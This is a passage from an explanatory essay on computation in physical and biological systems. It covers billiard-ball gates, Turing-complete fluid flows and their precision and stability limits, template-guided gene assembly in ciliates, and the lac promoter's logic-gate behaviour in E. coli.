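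| Ball on A | Ball on B | Where balls leave |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On the two collision paths |
| Yes | No | Straight along A |
| No | Yes | Straight along B |
| No | No | Nowhere |

A ball on a collision path means that A and B were both 1, so the crossing is an AND gate. It can also serve as a NOT gate if the operator always sends a ball along A, because a ball then continues straight along that path only when nothing arrives on B. AND and NOT are enough to build any logic circuit, and angled walls can steer the balls from one crossing to the next.

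The design fits Wolpert and Korbel's definition of emulation. The walls determine the circuit, and the balls' positions after each round of collisions show the values of the gates that have just acted. An observer can therefore follow the calculation at every stage.

The balls are universal because they can implement any circuit, but this is weaker than Turing-completeness. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, warns that people often confuse the two. A circuit without memory accepts inputs of one fixed size, so it can do no more than a lookup table. Balls travelling in loops can supply memory, but to run every possible program the machine would need unlimited room for more balls and walls.

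Fredkin and Toffoli assumed perfect aim. Suppose the balls are 5 centimetres wide and roll 50 centimetres between collisions, and one starts 0.0001 degrees off course towards a ball at rest. It hits slightly to one side of the centre, and the struck ball leaves along the line joining the two centres. Because the first ball rolled ten times its own width, that line is off by about ten times the original error. After five such collisions the error is about 10 degrees, and the last ball struck misses its target. Aiming ten times more accurately allows only one more collision. The right-angled collisions in the gate magnify errors by a similar factor.

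Frictionless balls cannot correct errors in one another's paths, whereas a transistor gate uses its power supply to restore a weakened signal. Correcting an error means bringing slightly different states to the same state. Two different states of a frictionless system never merge, because every motion could also run backwards.

### A tape written into a position

In the early 1990s Cristopher Moore found a way to store a Turing machine's whole tape in the position of a single point. In the example tape 101.1001, the dot marks the machine's place and every cell beyond the ends holds 0. Writing each 1 to the right of the dot as a 2 and reading the result in base three gives 0.2002, which is 2/3 + 2/81, or about 0.691. The symbols to the left, read outwards from the dot, give 0.202 in the same way, or about 0.741. These two numbers are the point's coordinates in a square.

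A step of the machine is now simple arithmetic:

| Action | Row | Left coordinate | Right coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 101.1001 | 0.741 | 0.691 |
| Change the first symbol on the right to 0 | 101.0001 | 0.741 | 0.025 |
| Move one place to the right | 1010.001 | 0.247 | 0.074 |

Changing the symbol subtracts 2/3 from the right coordinate. Moving then multiplies the right coordinate by 3 and divides the left one by 3. If the symbol that crosses the dot is a 1, the move also subtracts 2 from the right coordinate and adds 2/3 to the left. A few extra symbols next to the dot record the machine's internal state. Each step depends only on the symbols near the dot, so the rule divides the square into a finite number of blocks. The rule moves each block and may also stretch it in one direction and squeeze it in the other.

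Moore called such a rule a generalized shift and proved that every Turing machine corresponds to one. The rewriting is essential because with a plain shift, as with the automaton that only moves its row to the left, someone would have to write the whole computation into the starting row.

### From a square to a fluid

*Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) turns this arithmetic into a flow. The construction starts from a reversible universal Turing machine, in which no two situations lead to the same next one, so that no two blocks land on top of one another. Because the coordinates never contain the digit 1, there are gaps between the blocks, which allow the separate movements to be joined into one smooth map of a disk.

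Cardona and colleagues designed a flow in which fluid circulates in a ring-shaped tube, with the disk lying across it. A speck that leaves the disk at one point travels round the ring and crosses the disk again at another. The crossing point changes on each lap exactly as the map requires, so each lap corresponds to one step of the Turing machine.

A fluid cannot follow every pattern one could draw, so Cardona and colleagues wanted a pattern that obeys the Euler equations, which describe an incompressible fluid without viscosity (internal friction). John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist, following a suggestion by Dennis Sullivan, had discovered that a large class of flows obeys these equations if one may choose how to measure distances in the space. Cardona and colleagues therefore designed the flow first and then chose a geometry to suit it.

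Their theorem concerns a three-dimensional sphere, a closed space like the surface of a ball but one dimension higher. On this sphere, with the specially chosen distances, there is a steady flow with the following property. For any Turing machine, any input and any finite string of symbols, one can compute a starting point and a region such that the path from that point enters the region if and only if the machine halts with that string in the middle of its tape.

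Members of the group later proved similar theorems under other conditions. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) covers flows that change over time, and *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) covers flows in ordinary space. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) covers viscous fluids.

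| | Viscosity | Space | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardona and colleagues | None | Three-dimensional sphere with specially chosen distances | Steady |
| *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* | None | Closed space with up to about 10<sup>35</sup> dimensions | Changing |
| *Towards a Fluid computer* | None | Ordinary, infinite three-dimensional space | Steady |
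| Dyhr and colleagues | Any amount | Certain closed three-dimensional spaces with altered distances | Steady |

Viscosity would stop the flow on the sphere. Cardona and colleagues calculated that if the flow starts at *M* times its original speed in a fluid of viscosity ν, it keeps its shape but its speed falls in proportion to *e*<sup>−ν*t*</sup>. However long the speck travels, it goes less far than it would have gone in time *M*/ν at the original speed. If each lap originally takes one unit of time and *M*/ν is 1,000, the machine can't complete more than 1,000 steps.

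Dyhr and colleagues avoided this problem by using harmonic flows, in which the viscous forces cancel everywhere. The simplest example is a fluid that moves at the same velocity throughout, so that no layer rubs against another. The three-dimensional sphere has no harmonic flows, but some other closed spaces do, such as a box in which anything that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. These spaces have no walls, so they leave out the drag between a real liquid and its container. The group also had to change the distances in the space, and they describe the change as generally not small. They left open whether viscous flows that change over time can be universal.

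### How exact the position must be

A tape of 100 cells, with three possible symbols in each, has 3<sup>100</sup> possible arrangements, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. When the machine is at one end of the tape, all 100 cells are on the same side of the dot, so a single coordinate has to distinguish every arrangement. The experimenter would have to set the speck's position to about one part in 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, and even more precisely because of the gaps between blocks.

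In a tank one metre wide, this requires placing the speck to within 2 × 10<sup>−48</sup> metres. A water molecule is about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres across, and the fluid equations, which ignore molecules, stop applying at scales well above that. Even if someone could place the speck to within the width of a molecule, one coordinate would hold only about 20 cells, or 32 bits. This agrees with Akhlaghpour's estimate that the digits of a physical quantity can realistically supply less than a few dozen bits of memory. Proofs that recurrent neural networks are universal also depend on unlimited precision.

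Each extra tape cell here requires three times the precision, whereas a paper tape needs only one more square of paper. Errors also grow during the computation, as they do with the balls. Each move to the right triples any error in the right coordinate, so an error the width of a molecule would grow to a metre after about 20 such moves.

### Structural stability

Placing the speck perfectly would not be enough, because the flow also has to be exactly right. A system is structurally stable if its behaviour keeps its form when the laws governing it change very slightly. A pendulum with friction eventually hangs still, and it would still do so with slightly more or less friction. A pendulum without friction swings for ever, but the slightest friction would bring it to rest, so it is not structurally stable.

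A system is structurally stable if a tiny change in its laws leaves the overall pattern of its paths the same. Some chaotic systems are structurally stable, even though a tiny change in their starting state leads to a very different path. Nothing prevents such systems from existing in nature.

Moore thought structural stability was a reasonable test of whether a system could be built or could occur naturally. In 1998 he conjectured that finite-dimensional systems cannot be universal if they are structurally stable, or typical in some other reasonable sense. A finite-dimensional system's state consists of a fixed number of quantities, such as the three coordinates of a speck. The conjecture does not cover Rule 110 on an unlimited row, where every cell adds another quantity. In 2020 Akhlaghpour reported that the conjecture had not been disproved, and that no finite-dimensional system shown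 to be universal was structurally stable.

In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) have since proved a version of the conjecture for structurally stable systems that evolve in steps by a smooth, reversible rule. They require a simulation to tolerate some error. Each configuration of the Turing machine must correspond to a small region instead of a single point, and every point in the region must lead to the correct next region.

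The proof uses the fact that every path in such a system eventually settles towards one of a limited number of sets. A universal machine can hold any number of different values indefinitely. Each value needs its own region that paths never leave, and each region must contain at least one of the sets. With enough values, there would have to be more regions than sets, which is impossible.

A simpler argument shows that the flow on the sphere cannot tolerate errors in this way. A machine that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on needs a separate region for each number, and the flow must carry each region into the next. The flow preserves volume, so no region can be smaller than the first, and infinitely many regions of that size cannot fit in the sphere's finite volume. The same argument applies to frictionless balls in a closed box, if volume is measured over velocities as well as positions.

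Cotler and Rezchikov constructed a universal map of a disk that tolerates errors because it can shrink areas. But longer tapes correspond to smaller regions, so the error it tolerates falls towards zero as the tape grows. Their own theorem implies that this map is not structurally stable either.

The part of Moore's conjecture about typical systems remains open in general, but Rojas and Yampolsky (2026) have a result for one well-known family in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*. They studied the formula *ax*(1 − *x*), where *a* is fixed between 0 and 4. They start with *x* = 0.5, apply the formula repeatedly, and write 0 for each result below 0.5 and 1 for any other. With *a* = 3.9, the results begin 0.975, 0.095, 0.335, 0.869, 0.443, so the sequence begins 10010. Each yes-or-no question has its own string of digits, chosen in advance, and the answer is yes if that string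 ever appears in the sequence.

This system is Turing-complete for some values of *a*, but a randomly chosen *a* has zero probability of being one of them. For almost every value, an ordinary program that can look up the digits of *a* finds the system's answers in polynomial time. This supports Moore's conjecture, although the system only has to answer questions, not reproduce a machine's steps.

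### Output and intermediate steps

Wolpert and Korbel say that the universal flows do not emulate Turing machines in their sense, because the definition of universality used for these flows only links halting to a path entering a region. To find 2 + 3 with the flow on the sphere, someone would have to guess an answer, encode the guess in the starting point, and wait. The path eventually enters the region if the guess is 5, but if the guess is 6 it never does, and the observer never finds out that it won't. Running the flow for every possible guess at once would eventually reveal the answer, but a second system would have to keep track of all the runs. Wolpert and Korbel also object that the definition does not match the machine's intermediate steps to anything in the flow.

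The first objection does not apply to every construction. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) explains that in some other constructions, the starting point depends only on the machine and its input, and each possible output has its own region. An observer could then learn the output by seeing which region the path enters. The second objection is correct about the definition, but the flow on the sphere has more structure than the definition requires. Each time the speck crosses the disk, its coordinates encode the entire tape, so an observer with unlimited precision could read every step, including the output.

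### Questions that no method can answer

The theorems do establish a limit on prediction. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's code and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D receives its own code, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible.

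The same limit applies to the flow on the sphere. Suppose a method could determine, for every starting point and region, whether the path from that point ever enters the region. One could then learn whether any given program halts by working out the corresponding point and region and applying the method. No method can do this for every program, so the question about paths is undecidable, meaning that no method can answer it in every case.

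Undecidability is a different obstacle from chaos. Forecasters can predict a chaotic system further ahead by measuring its present state more accurately. Here, no general method can determine whether the speck ever enters the region, even when the starting point and the laws are known exactly. This obstacle applies only to questions with no time limit, since calculating 1,000 laps shows whether the speck enters the region within 1,000 laps. Even without a time limit, the answer may be easy to prove for many particular starting points.

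Wolpert and Korbel describe similar results in quantum physics. No algorithm can determine in general whether a system of many quantum particles has a gap between its lowest energy and the next, or whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium. They note that physicists can still debate whether such results describe nature or are only artefacts of the mathematics in physical theories.

### Why an ocean is not a computer

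Much of this research has a mathematical purpose. Terence Tao suggested that a flow able to compute might be programmed to copy itself at smaller and smaller scales until its speed became infinite, which would show that the Navier-Stokes equations for viscous fluids can break down. González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025), in *Universality in computable dynamical systems*, wrote that nobody had yet achieved this. They also acknowledged that the universal systems they surveyed "are not in principle physically realizable", and listed building a physical device as an open problem.

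The theorems show that at least one solution of the Navier-Stokes equations is universal, in a space whose geometry the mathematicians were mostly free to choose. The Atlantic obeys these equations to a good approximation, but the theorems do not show that its particular flow, with its coasts, winds and ordinary distances, can compute whatever that solution can.

The theorems therefore show that certain idealised flows have computational capacity. They do not show that an ocean does, because nobody could impose the required flow on it or prepare a sufficiently exact starting state. They also give no evidence of performance or use.

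Fluids can still compute by other means. Engineers have built logic gates in which a jet of air or liquid clings to one of two channels, and a smaller jet switches it to the other. The channel the jet follows stands for 0 or 1, so small disturbances don't change the bit, and a larger memory needs more gates rather than more precise ones.

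## Gene assembly in ciliates

Ciliates are a group of at least 8,000 species of single-celled organisms, named after the fine hairs, or cilia, that cover them. Each cell has two kinds of nucleus. The working nucleus, or macronucleus, holds the genes that the cell uses from day to day. The germline nucleus, or micronucleus, is mostly inactive until two cells mate. The mating cells exchange nuclei that carry half the usual germline DNA, and in each cell the incoming nucleus fuses with one that stayed behind. The old working nucleus breaks down, and the cell builds a new one from a copy of the fused DNA.

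In the ciliate *Oxytricha*, the germline copies of most genes are split into pieces separated by unneeded DNA. Some genes are also scrambled, with their pieces out of order or back to front. One gene in *Oxytricha nova* has 14 pieces. The odd-numbered pieces up to 11 come first, followed by the even-numbered ones up to 12, and pieces 13 and 14 stand at the end. To make a working copy, the cell has to remove the unneeded DNA and join the pieces in the right order.

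Gene assembly in *Oxytricha trifallax* takes more than 225,000 cutting and joining events, according to Walker, Akematsu and colleagues (2025), in *Relaxed DNA substrate specificity of transposases involved in programmed genome rearrangement*. The cell discards over 90% of its germline DNA, shrinking it from about 500 million letters to about 50 million. The new nucleus has over 18,000 different chromosomes, most of them carrying a single gene. *The architecture of a scrambled genome reveals massive levels of genomic rearrangement* reports more than 3,500 scrambled genes. That number is unusually high even among ciliates. *Paramecium* has no known scrambled genes and *Tetrahymena* has four confirmed ones, according to Feng, Neme and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative genomics reveals insight into the evolutionary origin of massively scrambled genomes*.

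A strand of DNA is a string written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, so it is digital. A longer message is stored in a longer strand, rather than in a more exact position as in the fluid flows. In the late 1990s the biologist Laura Landweber and the computer scientist Lila Kari began to study how ciliates cut and join their DNA, treating these steps as operations on strings, and concluded that ciliates might be universal computers.

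### Pointers and rings

Each piece in the germline DNA ends with the same short sequence that begins the piece that should follow it. Biologists call these repeats pointers. When two pieces join, one copy of the pointer stays between them.

Landweber and Kari (1999), in *The evolution of cellular computing*, modelled the joining with two operations. The first acts on a single strand that contains the pointer *x* twice:

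*uxwxv* → *uxv* + •*wx*

The other letters stand for stretches of DNA of any length. The strand folds so that the two copies of *x* meet, and everything between them leaves as a ring, along with one copy of *x*. The dot marks the ring, which has no beginning and can be read from any point. The operation also works in reverse, so a ring can enter a strand that has the same pointer. In the second operation, two strands that share a pointer swap tails:

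*uxv* + *u*′*xv*′ → *uxv*′ + *u*′*xv*

Landweber and Kari worked through a gene whose pieces are in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. In the table, *p* is the pointer that joins piece 1 to piece 2, *q* joins 2 to 3, and *r* joins 3 to 4. The letters *f*, *g* and *h* are unneeded DNA, and S and E mark where the finished gene should start and end.

| Step | Strand | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *p* 2 *q f r* 4 E *g* S 1 *p h q* 3 *r* | None |
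| Recombine at *p* | *p h q* 3 *r* | 2 *q f r* 4 E *g* S 1 *p* |
| Recombine at *q* | *p h q f r* 4 E *g* S 1 *p* 2 *q* 3 *r* | None |
| Recombine at *r* | *p h q f r* | 4 E *g* S 1 *p* 2 *q* 3 *r* |
| Cut the ring at S and E | S 1 *p* 2 *q* 3 *r* 4 E | None |

In the first step, the end of the ring meets its beginning, which puts piece 1 next to piece 2. The second step puts the ring back into the strand in front of piece 3, and the third brings piece 4 into place. The cell keeps the finished gene and discards the rest. Starting with *r* instead of *p* produces the same gene in the same number of steps.

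Each recombination makes one joint, so 50 pieces need 49 recombinations. Landweber and Kari remark that once the cell has "decided" which stretches are pieces and which repeats are pointers, the rest is sorting, in a number of steps proportional to the number of pieces. This is easier than sorting names, which a computer has to compare with one another, because each piece already carries a label that matches the next piece.

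The decision is harder because pointers are short. They average nine letters between scrambled pieces and four between unscrambled ones. In *Oxytricha trifallax*, the gene for an enzyme that copies DNA has 51 pieces. The pointer between its first two pieces is AGATA, which occurs eight times in the finished gene and also inside another pointer, GAGAGATAGA. The last pointer is AT. If the four letters were equally common and randomly arranged, AGATA would occur nearly half a million times in the germline DNA. Landweber and Kari therefore concluded that pointers are necessary but not sufficient, and that finding the right ones might take more resources than any other part of the computation.

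### Adleman's seven cities

Landweber and Kari compared this search to an experiment that the computer scientist Leonard Adleman published in 1994. Adleman used DNA to find a route through seven cities joined by one-way roads. The route had to start at one given city, end at another and visit every city exactly once. Mathematicians call such a route a Hamiltonian path. One set of DNA strands stood for the cities and a second set for the roads. Each road strand could join the end of one city strand to the beginning of another. In the test tube, the strands assembled themselves into many possible routes. Adleman then screened out every route that began or ended in the wrong place, skipped a city or visited one twice.

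In the comparison, the pieces of a gene are cities and the pointers are roads, so a gene in 50 pieces is a 50-city problem. Landweber called solving it "an astounding feat of DNA computation" in a newspaper article reproduced in Princeton University's *With DNA, Simple Cells Perform Acrobatic Feats of Computation*.

Such a puzzle is hard when there are many roads to choose from and few combinations of them work. The number of cities alone does not make it hard. If only one road leaves each city, a traveller can solve a puzzle with a million cities by following the road. Similarly, if every pointer were unique, each piece could join to only one next piece. Repeated pointers allow false joins, so whether the cell faces a hard problem depends on whether something else rules those out.

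The cell also screens the assembled molecules, though more crudely than Adleman did. It adds protective caps, called telomeres, to the ends of its new chromosomes, and Landweber and Kari expected it to keep only molecules with the right sequence for a cap at both ends. This would remove many wrong assemblies, but not those with the correct ends and two middle pieces swapped.

Landweber and Kari asked "what is the actual problem being solved?" in the abstract of a talk, *On the computational properties of gene assembly*. They conjectured that lining up the pointers might resemble Adleman's puzzle. They also suggested that choosing which segments to keep might be equivalent to a satisfiability problem, which requires finding yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true. Such problems can be very hard because the choices constrain one another. Setting one value to "yes" may force another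 to "no", which may conflict with a third. The abstract gives no evidence that the cell's choices interact in this way.

### Adding context

The universality proof needed one more assumption. In Landweber and Kari (2002), *Universal Molecular Computation in Ciliates*, recombination at a pointer also depends on the sequences around it. The model includes a list of permitted pairs, written

(*a*, *x*, *b*) ~ (*a*′, *x*, *b*′)

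Two copies of *x* may recombine if one has *a* before it and *b* after it, the other has *a*′ before it and *b*′ after it, and this pair of contexts is on the list. The assumption had a biological motive, because pointers alone are too short to identify the right joints.

Recombination that depends on context can carry out the rules of a Turing machine. One part of the starting strand holds the data. It spells out the tape, with the machine's state written just before the symbol being scanned. The other part holds the program, which contains the result of every rule, set off by markers. Suppose a machine in state *s* that reads 1 should write 0, move right and enter state *t*. The strand must then replace *s*1 with 0*t*. One recombination cuts 0*t* out of the program as a ring, a second inserts the ring beside *s*1 in the data, and a third removes *s*1 as another ring. The list of contexts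 ensures that a ring can enter only where its rule applies.

Landweber and Kari concluded that these cells may "in principle" have the capacity for "at least any computation carried out by an electronic computer". The proof covers recombination systems whose strands and context lists can be chosen freely, so it applies to *Oxytricha* only if the cell has suitable strands and context lists.

### What a cell would need

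The first requirement is a starting strand whose markers and instructions spell out a Turing machine, and nobody has found such a program in germline DNA. A simpler explanation is that the scrambled genes arose through gradual duplication and decay. Feng and colleagues found that these genes are often associated with local duplications, which supports this theory. Suppose an accident duplicates a gene. The cell needs only one good copy of each part, so mutations can ruin different parts of the two copies. If the odd-numbered parts survive in one copy and the even-numbered parts in the other, the pieces end up in an order such as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6. The 14-piece gene has much the same pattern.

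The second requirement is copies. Cutting an instruction out of a strand uses it up, so a machine that applies the same rule again needs another copy of the strand. The theorem allows as many copies as the computation requires. *Widespread 3D genome reorganization precedes programmed DNA rearrangement in Oxytricha trifallax* (Villano, Prahlad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developing nucleus in *Oxytricha* has about 32 copies of the germline DNA 24 hours after the cells are mixed for mating, before most of the rearrangement begins. If each copy supplied each instruction once, no rule could apply more than about 32 times, and Turing's machine for printing 0 and 1 alternately would soon stop. This shortage is like a laptop's limited memory, and more copies would relieve it, but it severely limits a cell that supposedly computes anything an electronic computer can.

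The third requirement is molecular machinery that acts only in the listed contexts. Transposases probably do much of the cutting. These enzymes come from mobile stretches of DNA present in more than 34,000 copies in the germline nucleus. When earlier researchers suppressed all three families of transposase genes, rearrangement stalled. Because so many copies make the enzymes hard to study in *Oxytricha*, Walker and colleagues put the gene for one into the bacterium *E. coli*. The enzyme cut the bacterium's DNA in many places, with only a loose preference for certain short sequences, whereas related enzymes usually have strict target requirements. Bacteria lack the other molecules that guide rearrangement in *Oxytricha*, so the enzyme may be more selective there. But the result suggests that much of the precision comes from something other than the enzyme, and a context list for a Turing machine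 would require great precision.

### Templates and finite automata

Other theorists proposed that a template guides each joint. The template is a strand that matches the pointer, the end of one piece and the start of the next, so it holds the two pieces together in the right order. The template is also a form of context. It is closer to what experiments later found than Landweber and Kari's list is, but it gives the system much less computational power.

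A template *aXb* joins a strand ending in *aX* to one beginning with *Xb*, producing a strand that contains *aXb*. The join depends only on the few letters the template covers, so *X* acts like the state of a finite automaton, limiting what can come next without recording the strand's length or what came earlier. Mark Daley and Ian McQuillan proved that repeated joining of this kind, even with infinitely many templates of a suitably regular form, can generate only regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. The set of all balanced strings of brackets is not regular.

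Turing-completeness requires further controls, which Kari and Rahman (2010) describe in *Ciliate Gene Unscrambling with Fewer Templates*. Daley and McQuillan added conditions on the soon-to-be-discarded DNA next to the joint, but their proof used an infinite set of templates. Kari and Rahman made the set finite by adding "permitting contexts", sequences that must occur somewhere in the two strands, possibly far from the joint. Their construction also needs a filter to discard malformed strands and a final step to erase the markers.

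A computation in this system takes many recombinations. Its templates apply the machine's rules at the right-hand end of a strand, so to change a symbol in the middle, the system first has to move the symbols after it to the left-hand end, one at a time. Each move takes four recombinations, so reaching the middle of a 1,000-symbol strand would take about 2,000. Kari and Rahman also point out that a cell would need enough copies of every template, in the right place at the right time.

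The theorems show that certain recombination systems are universal, and that template-guided systems without extra controls are not. They do not show that *Oxytricha* has the capacity for universal computation. Giving it that capacity would require writing a new genome and probably supplying new enzymes that recognize its markers, which is closer to rebuilding the cell than to preparing it.

### The parent's copy

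After the proof, Landweber's laboratory found that the cell has another source of information about which pieces belong together. Before the old working nucleus breaks down, the cell makes long RNA copies of that nucleus's chromosomes. RNA is similar to DNA and can pair with DNA that has a matching sequence. *Thousands of RNA-cached copies of whole chromosomes are present in the ciliate* reports complete copies of thousands of the old nucleus's chromosomes during development. These copies contain the pieces in their correct order and travel to the new nucleus, where they guide the assembly of the new chromosomes.

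Two kinds of experiment support this. In one, researchers suppressed particular template RNAs, and the matching chromosomes came out faulty or in smaller amounts. In the other, they injected artificial templates with some of the pieces in a different order. The review *Programmed genome rearrangements in ciliates* reports that the cells then made chromosomes resembling the injected template.

Injecting altered RNA templates gives better evidence than suppressing templates. Suppression shows only that gene assembly needs the template, just as jamming a transistor in the 6502 microprocessor shows only that a process needs that transistor. An altered template changes only the information that the cell receives, and the new chromosome changes in the corresponding way. The order of pieces in the RNA must therefore help determine their order in the DNA.

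A second set of RNAs, each 27 letters long, affects which DNA the cell keeps. The cell makes millions of them from the old working nucleus, and they mark matching stretches of germline DNA for protection. Injecting artificial ones that match a normally discarded stretch can make the cell keep it. This weakens the comparison with satisfiability, because a short RNA can mark one segment for keeping regardless of which others are kept.

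In a related experiment, Miller, Neme and colleagues (2021, *Transcribed germline-limited coding sequences in Oxytricha trifallax*) studied genes that the cell normally uses during development and then deletes. Twelve hours after mixing the mating cells, they injected long artificial RNAs matching some of these genes. The genes could then survive in the new working nucleus, and cells that kept them continued to transcribe them outside the usual period.

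An altered arrangement can also pass to later generations, because the new working nucleus supplies the templates for the next mating. The review *Roles of Noncoding RNAs in Ciliate Genome Architecture* describes this as direct inheritance of changes in the parent's working nucleus. The output of one assembly is therefore part of the input to the next.

Recent work suggests how the cell might narrow its search for the right pieces. Villano and colleagues mapped which parts of the germline DNA lie close together inside the nucleus. Twenty-four hours after mixing, the DNA had separated into two compartments of nearly equal size. The segments that the cell would keep were more than twice as likely to be in one compartment as in the other, and contacts between different chromosomes had tripled. Much of the DNA is therefore sorted in space before most of the cutting begins. In 1999 Landweber and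 Kari had assumed that some structural arrangement brought the right pointers together. The new map supports a general version of that assumption, though it does not show how each piece reaches its neighbour.

### Sorting from a copy

The evidence for performance is strong if the task is to assemble pieces of DNA in the order given by a template. *Oxytricha* does this whenever it builds a new working nucleus after mating, without a researcher's preparation. The objection to Putnam's rock does not apply, because the cell follows artificial templates as well as inherited ones, so its behaviour is not a single run that someone labelled afterwards. The encoding is also simple and fixed in advance, since the order of sequences in the RNA stands for the same order in the DNA.

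There is also good evidence that the cell uses the result of gene assembly. During ordinary growth it reads its genes from the working nucleus, so its later behaviour depends on what the assembly produced. Miller and colleagues' experiment shows this directly for the choice of which DNA to keep, because keeping different DNA led to different gene activity.

It is less clear that "computation" is the best word. The process manipulates digital sequences according to a rule, which is roughly what Piccinini's account requires, and a program that did the same thing to strings of letters would certainly count as computing. But the template already contains the correct order of the pieces, so the cell has to match each piece to its place without having to work out the order. If the theory of duplication and decay is right, the working copy of a gene had its parts in that order before the germline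 copy became scrambled, so no ancestor had to find it by searching through alternatives, as Adleman's experiment did with routes.

"Template-guided sorting" describes the process more exactly. The process is a computation in the modest sense that sorting a list is, and it has little to do with the 50-city puzzle or the Turing machine. Its templates are patterns for matching, unlike the stored instructions in a separate proposal that all cells run programs in RNA.

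The comparison with a search could still be partly right. Most pointers are not unique, and the cell may try several wrong matches before a template holds the right pieces together. Landweber and Kari asked in 1999 whether the cell goes through plausible intermediate arrangements or follows a fixed path, and how often it makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues describe the result as more accurate than that of any other known natural gene-editing system, but either route could produce an accurate result.

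## Genetic and protein switches in cells

*Oxytricha* reorders its genes only after mating, but every cell turns genes up and down throughout its life. Biologists often describe this regulation as logic. The standard example is the *lac* genes, three genes that allow the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to feed on lactose, the sugar in milk. In the usual textbook account, an AND gate controls these genes, with the presence of lactose and the absence of glucose as its two inputs.

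### The *lac* promoter

To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and builds a protein from the copy. The enzyme that makes the copy, RNA polymerase, starts at a stretch of DNA called a promoter. The three *lac* genes share one promoter. The first codes for an enzyme that splits lactose into glucose and galactose, and the second codes for a permease, a protein that brings lactose into the cell. The role of the third is less clear.

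A protein called LacI blocks the promoter by binding to the DNA nearby, often at two sites at once, so that the DNA between the sites forms a loop. When lactose enters the cell, some of it turns into allolactose, which makes LacI release the DNA. This alone produces little activity because the promoter is weak. ROTEL's *One promoter can be regulated by both activators and repressors*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that the promoter's sequence does not fully match the standard promoter sequence. Another protein, CRP, helps the polymerase bind, but only when CRP is carrying a small molecule called cAMP. The cell makes less cAMP when it has glucose.

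| Lactose | Glucose | LacI | CRP | Expected activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | Blocks | Mostly inactive | Very low |
| Absent | Absent | Blocks | Active | Low |
| Present | Present | Lets go | Mostly inactive | Low |
| Present | Absent | Lets go | Active | High |

The name of the gate depends on the encoding. Hermsen, Tans and ten Wolde (2006), in *Transcriptional Regulation by Competing Transcription Factor Modules*, take the two proteins as inputs and call it an ANDN gate, which is on when CRP is active and LacI is not. This only changes the labels, like letting a high voltage stand for 0. It matters more whether the promoter has just two levels of activity, as a gate should. Hermsen and colleagues call such stretches of DNA "analog implementations of logic gates" and add that the *lac* promoter is not a perfect gate.

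### Mapping the promoter's response

Setty, Mayo and colleagues (2003), in *Detailed map of a cis-regulatory input function*, measured the response in living cells. They attached the *lac* promoter to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that the culture brightened faster when the promoter was more active. Instead of the two sugars, they used about a hundred combinations of cAMP and IPTG, a synthetic chemical that releases LacI as allolactose does. The natural promoter showed four levels of activity, with two thresholds for each input, whereas a clean gate would show two levels, with one threshold for each input. Its response lay between AND and OR.

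Mayo, Setty and colleagues at the same laboratory then tested what other responses were possible. In *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* (2006), they changed three to nine DNA letters where the proteins bind. Of 62 altered promoters, 25 produced a detectable glow, and these included 12 different sequences. They measured each sequence's response to 88 combinations of the chemicals. Some were close to a pure AND gate, some were close to a pure OR gate, and others responded mainly to IPTG.

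No other kind of gate appeared, and Mayo and colleagues' model of the binding explains why. Adding either chemical can raise the promoter's activity but never lower it. Of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, only six have this property: AND, OR, a copy of the first input, a copy of the second, always on and always off. An XOR gate is impossible because it would have to switch off when the second chemical was added. Making one would require a larger change, such as moving the site where CRP binds so that CRP blocks the polymerase instead of helping it.

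The input called "no cAMP" in these experiments was not quite what it seemed. The cells grew on glucose, which should have stopped them making cAMP of their own, but Kuhlman, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *Quantitative Characterization of Combinatorial Transcriptional Control of the Lactose Operon*, suspected that they still made some. In ordinary cells supplied with IPTG, adding cAMP raised the promoter's activity only about threefold. After the researchers deleted the gene for the enzyme that makes cAMP, the same addition raised it about a hundredfold. They also deleted the genes for the permease and for an enzyme that breaks cAMP down. Their fitted curves for the resulting strain imply these activities, in the study's units:

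| | No IPTG | Plenty of IPTG |
|---|---|---|
| No cAMP | 0.02 | About 5 |
| 1 millimolar cAMP | 0.7 | About 1,100 |

Each chemical alone gives less than half a percent of the activity that the two give together, so in this strain the promoter is close to a clean AND gate. The promoter has the capacity to act as an AND gate, but cAMP in ordinary cells never falls low enough to count as a clear 0. When Kuhlman and colleagues grew unmodified cells on various sugars, the promoter's activity varied by a factor of nearly ten, rather than hundreds.

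The other input, IPTG, behaves more like a digital one. In ordinary cells, the fitted response curve rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum over about a 2.7-fold increase in IPTG concentration. The increase needed is 5.4-fold without the permease gene, and 9-fold without both the permease gene and CRP. The permease sharpens the response because it lets in more IPTG, which switches on production of more permease. With lactose, this feedback can make a cell either switch fully on or stay off. Measuring a whole culture can hide this, since a half-bright culture may consist of half-active cells or a mixture of bright and dark ones.

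Most of these results come from a single laboratory strain and its descendants. To see how typical that strain was, Phillips, Widmann and colleagues put a *lac* promoter that makes cells glow when active into 21 natural isolates and two laboratory strains (*Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates*, 2019). One isolate, from a related species without LacI, glowed with or without IPTG. Across the collection, IPTG alone gave 18% to 83% of the maximum response, and cAMP alone gave 5% to 36%. Some strains therefore needed both chemicals, while others depended mostly on IPTG.

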